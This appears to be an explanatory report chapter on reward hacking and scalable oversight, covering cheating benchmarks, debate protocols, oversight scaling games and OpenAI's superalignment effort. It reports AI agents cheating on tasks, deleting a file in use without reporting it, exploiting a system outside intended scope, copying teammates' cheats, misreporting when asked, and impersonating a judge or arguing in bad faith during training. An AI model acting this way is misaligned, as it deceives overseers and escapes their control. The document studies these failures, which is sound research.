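The experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduced 8,993 tasks to test whether models that learn to cheat when little is at stake also cheat elsewhere, and reports that they do. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models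 which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker's reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

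The differences among the 20 models were enormous:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

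These results support the view that ordinary engineering will solve the problem. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating does not always increase with ability. The cheating rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The estimates are imprecise, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the improvement is probably real. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

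If the 0.8% rate carried over to an office that gave an agent 500 similar tasks a day, the agent would cheat about four times a day. The rate may not carry over, because repeating a scenario many times improves the estimate for that scenario but not for situations the test leaves out. Suppose that one situation in a hundred leads a model to cheat badly. If Gray Swan had drawn its 25 scenarios at random, there would be a 78% chance that it had included none of those situations.

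Results from other tests vary just as widely. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the best model never took one. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. MIRI wants AI development to stop, so it has a reason to pick alarming cases, but the finding still shows how much the rate of cheating can depend on the tasks.

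The measured rate of cheating can also depend on how testers detect it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an AI model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the most of five models, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into tasks so that software, rather than a human or AI judge, can record when a model uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for those loopholes.

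An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work in view, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

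### How good the case for optimism is

The council's objective is much cruder than what developers use now. A model learns a lot about human wishes from pretraining, and people who compare its answers can mark down rude, dangerous or dishonest ones without first writing a formula for any of these faults. An objective learned this way leaves out far less than "maximise clicks". Optimists can also point out that models usually do what people mean in ordinary use, and that developers notice and correct many of the failures.

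Written principles strengthen this reply, because a model that can apply a principle to an unfamiliar request needs fewer examples. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, and their models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test. AISI also thinks that a model's tendency to cheat depends heavily on how developers train it. But the two companies' training differs from their rivals' in many other ways, so nobody can tell from the ranking how much the principles helped.

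Much of the recent evidence concerns AI systems that understand a principle but don't act on it. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A clearer statement of the objective would hardly have helped, because the agent had already identified what its designers intended. Both of its reasons for continuing also affect models in experiments. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models broke rules more often when the permitted route was blocked, and Vaid found that models copied cheating teammates.

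AI agents also go wrong in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about them. An AI model sorted the complaints, nobody verified them, and people seldom post about tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are more useful as a guide to what goes wrong. Only 6% involved reward hacking, while 43% involved overeagerness, in which an agent does more than its user asked. A model could therefore do very well on a test for cheating and still often fail to follow its user's intentions. About four in five complaints described little or no lasting harm, but 121 described critical or irreversible harm.

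In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that they trusted Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. But if they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that developers have found the right objective, and it will become weaker as the models improve.

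### Whether alignment is solvable, or would be enough

In November 2026 Gerrit Großmann, a German computer scientist, argued in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the project of aligning AI is misguided. He claims that people have no single, stable set of values to align a system with, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet even a well-defined target in every situation, and that aligned systems could still do serious harm together.

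The first claim creates a difficulty for preference training. Suppose three raters rank three answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical work avoids this problem by imagining one person and one machine.

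But people don't have to agree on everything to agree that an AI system shouldn't break into another company or disable its own off switch. So for the control problem, the objective can be much narrower than human values as a whole. Großmann replies that nobody can identify every route to catastrophe in advance, because small effects can build on each other in a complex society. He is right, and that is a reason to add other safeguards while still trying to prevent the catastrophes people can foresee.

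Großmann's second claim, like the other impossibility results, rules out general guarantees but not success on a particular system or task. His argument about scale is better. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times in ten million, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether people can recover from each failure.

The third claim has the most evidence. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations out of AI agents trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical by the standards of those principles. Großmann acknowledges that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups might have exposed existing flaws. Either way, a developer who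 tests one copy of a model alone can't assume that a thousand copies working together will behave as well. Aligning each agent is therefore not enough, though a group of badly aligned agents would presumably be worse.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it. These are better questions than whether alignment is solved, because developers can make progress on them. LaCroix adds that even a perfectly specified objective can fail if people can't check what the system does. Preference training has this weakness built in, since a rater who can't tell a correct proof from a convincing but wrong one will reward both.

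## The reply that people, helped by AI, will check its work

A rater who can't find the mistake in a long proof may still recognise it once someone points to the right line. Many researchers therefore expect people to keep checking the work of highly capable systems with help from other AI systems. These assistants may be no more trustworthy than the system under review, so most research on scalable oversight looks for ways for an overseer to use their help without having to trust them.

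### Testing oversight without a superhuman system

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know which of the overseer's verdicts were right. They can't know that for questions nobody can answer, so they choose questions that experts can answer but the overseer alone can't. Non-experts supervise a model on these questions, and experts can grade the results afterwards. If the non-experts come close to the experts' accuracy, the method has made up for what they don't know. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022.

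An easier way to set up such a test is to withhold information from the judge. In the tests described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the experts are people or models that have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the non-expert judge hasn't read it. The experts can show the judge verified quotes. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Other researchers have a weak AI model judge a stronger one, which lets them run thousands of trials without recruiting anybody.

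Each of these substitutes is imperfect. A judge who hasn't read a story lacks access to the text but could still follow every argument about it. A weak AI judge may have different blind spots from people.

Even a real improvement in human judges' performance can be misleading. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple protocol. They suggest that people may have been answering for themselves whenever they knew the answer. In that way, a person and a model can outperform either one alone, but only while the person knows things the model doesn't.

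### Critiques and recursive reward modelling

The simplest kind of help is a written critique. Saunders and colleagues tested AI-written critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of computer code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the results: the critiques helped people find flaws, but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise. Critiques would keep up with more capable systems only if models got better at finding flaws faster than the flaws got harder to find.

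Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI assistants in layers. The first assistants are trained on tasks that people can judge. People then use those assistants to judge harder tasks, and train the next assistants on the results. A council might train one assistant to summarise engineering reports and another to check calculations, then use both to judge an AI system's plan for a bridge. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) points out that the method still needs correct answers at the bottom layer and may pass errors upwards. If each of five layers is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time.

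A critique can also be wrong, and a critique of that critique would need checking too. Debate turns this potentially endless series of checks into a game that ends.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. After training, the system can answer without a debate, because it has learned to give answers that it could defend.

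The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. It is clearly true in some cases. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, with one correctly saying 51,200 and the other saying 51,210. The judge has the list but no time to add it up.

In each round, both debaters split the disputed numbers into halves and state the total of each half. Each debater's two totals must add up to the figure that debater has already given. Since those figures differ, the debaters must disagree about the total of at least one half. The next round covers only that half.

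| Round | Numbers in each half | Honest debater's totals | Dishonest debater's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 25,700 and 25,500 | 25,700 and 25,510 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,600 and 12,900 | 12,610 and 12,900 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,250 and 6,350 | 6,250 and 6,360 |
| 10 | 1 | 47 and 52 | 47 and 62 |

The dishonest debater can choose where to hide the extra 10 but can't get rid of it, so after ten rounds the debaters disagree about a single number. The judge looks at the list, finds a 52, and declares the honest debater the winner. She has checked twenty additions and one number instead of 1,023 additions. A list of a billion numbers would take only thirty rounds.

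A debate about real work could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree about what a library does, and then about which version of the library the company uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

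### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues showed how powerful debate could be in theory by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. The algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If such a judge checks a single answer with its supporting evidence, it can settle the problems known as NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find. If two debaters argue in front of it, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and is generally believed to be much larger. One PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

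The theorem says that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Its proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every such problem can take the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, each *x* is a statement in the debate, and *H* is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater can make an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has a further statement, and so on, and at the end the judge says yes. A forced win in chess has the same pattern. The debater arguing for the correct answer always has a winning statement available.

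"Optimal play" is a very strong assumption because each debater must find the best possible statement every time, which could take an astronomical amount of computing. The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check, but human judges can be tired or favor confident speakers. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that people could supervise work that they couldn't judge on their own.

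"AI safety via debate" reported one small experiment. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a simple image classifier, received only the few pixels that the debaters revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The result is encouraging, but every revealed pixel was accurate, which can't be assumed of most statements in a debate.

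### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

The honest debater wins the argument about the sum because she can work out the total of any half. In other arguments, a debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the mistake is.

Suppose the debaters argue about whether a 600-digit number is prime. The honest debater knows from a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any of its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time for well-chosen numbers of this size. She can only guess which half to challenge, so to the judge she seems to be raising a weak objection to a good argument.

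Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in debate experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes the general form, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take the honest one exponential time to refute. This is a serious objection to the 2018 theorem, which avoids the problem only by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power.

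The same 2023 paper proposes a solution in which the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check. The honest side then needs only a realistic amount of computing, and the judge checks only a small, fixed number of steps. But the AI system that changed the program would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2023 paper, call this a significant sacrifice, since much of the appeal of debate was that nobody would have to write everything out.

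Their newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, changes the honest side's task so that the estimator never has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge what remains.

With the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance of being true. The prover would then have to show that one of these figures was too high or too low. If the prover can't find the factor either, its challenge is as likely to hurt its case as to help it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator will beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computing as the prover.

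The protocol's drawback is that it will reject some good arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't much affect the conclusion. For example, suppose an argument has a hundred independent steps, all of which must hold. If the estimator gives each step a 99% probability, the conclusion gets only 37%, even if every step is correct. An argument based on many overlapping tests of a program is more stable, because some doubt about any one test doesn't much affect the conclusion.

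This seems the safer way to fail, since an unstable argument makes people miss a useful answer rather than accept a false one. But many of the best arguments in mathematics are long chains in which each step depends on the last, and nobody knows how much valuable work the protocol would reject. The guarantee is also quite delicate. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

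Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They conclude that a good strategy can exist in theory even when training cannot find it. That is a reasonable worry about any proof of this kind, but their model, with only about a billion parameters, was so small that it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a leading model would learn.

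Another line of theory uses only one AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which that system proves its answers to a much weaker checker, so it has no opposing system to collude with.

### What judges do with a debate

The early experiments were disappointing. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results when skilled people debated questions about a story the judge couldn't see, but not when GPT-4 debated.

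Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes by judges of human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. It also observes that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Most people who use AI at work make such decisions every day, although their models are not assigned the wrong answer half the time.

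In 2024 Khan and colleagues used stronger language models as debaters and hid the story from the judges. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% with no help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue for.

Later the same year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Weak AI judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering on their own. Some of the earlier success probably came from debaters quoting a text that the judge couldn't read, and quotation doesn't help much when the difficulty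 lies in the reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. One model proposed an answer, another could agree or disagree with it, and the judge then decided whether the answer was correct. Neither model had to defend a position it would have rejected, so the comparison with consultancy was fairer than in most earlier work. The last column below shows how much debate improved a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

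| Task | Debater (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

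Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the two pairings with no clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Where debate worked, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers, cutting such mistakes by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to give similar ones.

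Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds made no measurable difference, although the theory depends on them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But Elasky and colleagues added a mathematics test in a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. This may be the most worrying result in the group for the control problem, because people can't raise their own capability as systems improve.

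### Debates in front of people

Human judges have their own opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

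Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and consultancy doesn't. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant.

The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group of that size 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that people will change a mistaken opinion after reading a debate, but it doesn't show that the debate makes them good judges.

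Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When groups voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate before deciding added nothing. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could accept these confident verdicts and send the rest for further review, but the rest made up about 72% of all verdicts.

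AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may have been chance. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges started much higher than the people did, which left some with little room to improve but can't explain why others got worse.

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels. When all three judges were copies of one model, a judge in the minority with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, judges in the minority corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. A company that asks several copies of the same model to review a piece of work may therefore get a more unanimous verdict that is no more accurate.

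### Training by debate

None of these experiments used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. The 2018 proposal is more demanding because it uses those verdicts as rewards in training, which gives the debaters many thousands of chances to discover what misleads the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that such training raised judges' accuracy by about four percentage points on questions about stories the judges could not see.

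Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the model began to fool the judge.

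In the debate version, the same model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts. If six were for Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison version, Alice submitted her solution directly to the judge.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such tricks. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's ability to recognise correct solutions stayed about the same, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

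Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. It was 77.3% when an automatic checker rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the perfect one. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they seem right. On tasks where nobody has the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that does little harm if they train for too long.

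The result also depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early trials without the limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a similar study by another team in which the solutions improved while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

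When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable again and made Alice more accurate. This is better evidence for longer debates than Elasky and colleagues found, perhaps because a judge that can't solve any of the problem alone benefits more from a reply.

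Bob was instructed to be an honest broker and to say so when Alice was right. Early in training he often did, but by the end he hardly ever conceded, because conceding reduced his reward. Alice and Bob were the same model, so the training that improved its answers also taught it to argue in bad faith. This is troubling for anyone who hopes debate will produce honest systems. Earlier work at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave in other ways. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive in other settings.

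Training did overcome some deliberate sabotage. Alice soon learned to ignore the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers, because right answers were easier to defend. They call this a mild test. A model with a settled aim of its own might be harder to change than one that had been told to misbehave.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Debate experiments use judges a little weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as this gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

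They rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

A player's rating in a particular game need not match its general ability. More general ability makes little difference to someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, or to a toddler learning chess. Engels and colleagues therefore had many language models play four games as both Guard and Houdini, and measured how much general ability helped in each role. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by users' votes. They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 points higher in general ability than the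 Guard.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who are trying to identify the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program that still passes its normal tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI system trying to escape from its developer | 9.4% |

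At this gap, the judge of a debate does barely better than guessing. Debate looks far safer than the others because a judge who guesses will succeed 50% of the time, while a villager or a code reviewer who guesses will nearly always fail.

The estimates allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to check a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the rules of a game give the Guard a 400-point advantage and Houdini has 400 points more general ability, the two are even, and a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. With four stages of 100 points, the total falls back to 52%. In a game that favours neither side, splitting the same 400-point gap into two stages lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

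So it matters a great deal whether a task favours the overseer. It also matters whether the overseer or the AI being overseen gains more from greater capability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but won no more often as debaters. More capable models succeeded more often at hiding flaws in code, but mainly because more of their programs worked as intended; the flaws were no harder to spot.

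The games are much simpler than the situations they represent. The researchers told the models to play the villain, and playing an escaping AI in a story doesn't show that a model could really escape. Another language model narrated the story and decided who had won. The hidden flaws were often obvious to human readers, whereas a real attack might spread across many files. The analysis assumes that two debaters will oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. It also treats the stages as separate, but if an early check failed, the model people then trusted could sabotage the later ones. The percentages illustrate how the method works, but they depend too much on the chosen games to be forecasts for any real system.

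### Use by AI companies

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a company using debate or a similar method in production. One may be doing so anyway, since AI companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, but a company that had made such a method work would have good reasons to announce it.

The experiments may explain why adoption has been slow. Debate training is harder to run and takes longer, since half of the effort goes into training the critic. Its clearest successes are in mathematics and code, where researchers need known answers to measure the results. A company that has known answers can usually get better results by training on them directly, as happened with the automatic checker in Google DeepMind's experiment. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works for the tasks where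 companies most need help, such as judging open-ended research or a long report.

The amount of AI work to check keeps growing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and people at Anthropic increasingly leave the checking to automatic reviews and look only at exceptions.

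## The reply that AI systems will solve the problem themselves

If AI systems can write most of a company's code, perhaps they can also do the research needed to keep AI systems under control. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 expected normal AI development to solve alignment. AI companies have since argued more specifically that people need only align an AI system good enough to do alignment research, and it will help them with the rest.

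### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. It acknowledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control a system much smarter than people, because its methods relied on people being able to judge a model's work. It aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, run it on a vast scale, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team. OpenAI gave the team a four-year deadline and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

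AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the first step in OpenAI's plan as building a "trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher". To make sure it was trustworthy, OpenAI proposed using AI assistants to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone, and automated searches to look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods could detect them.

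The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. One source said nobody had settled whether the team would get an equal share of the 20% each year or almost nothing until the fourth year. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, while Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

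The team never had the means to try its more ambitious ideas, so its experience is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked. But it does show a practical weakness in the plan. When AI systems do the research, both the researchers and the experiments need computing power. A company that wants its chips for products can then reduce the number of AI systems working on safety without dismissing anyone.

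OpenAI now has a broader aim and hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work at Anthropic, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

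In 2023 OpenAI promised to build an AI system that would do alignment research. The systems that companies describe now would do all kinds of AI research, including research that makes models more capable. They would help with control only if alignment research sped up enough to keep pace with capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

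### How a weak teacher can train a stronger student

The superalignment team's best-known experiment tested whether people could train a system that knew more than they did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the people and a large one for the highly capable system. The method has three steps:

1. Train the small model on a task using the right answers. This is the weak teacher. Have it label a new set of questions, mistakes included.
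2. Train the large model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers, to find out how well it can do. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The researchers then calculate how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student has closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student's score is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had seen the right answers would score 1.

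A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in pretraining, and the labels mainly bring out the relevant part. Suppose a teacher marks sums as right or wrong and mismarks four in ten at random. The errors follow no rule that the student could learn, so the simplest pattern in the marks is that correct sums are marked right. But if the teacher marks a sum right whenever its answer is a round number, the student can learn that rule instead. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may learn to imitate such systematic errors. People make them too, for example when they prefer confident answers to correct ones.

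Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
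| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The last task is the most relevant to alignment, because it is what the reward model does in preference training. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple preference training would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

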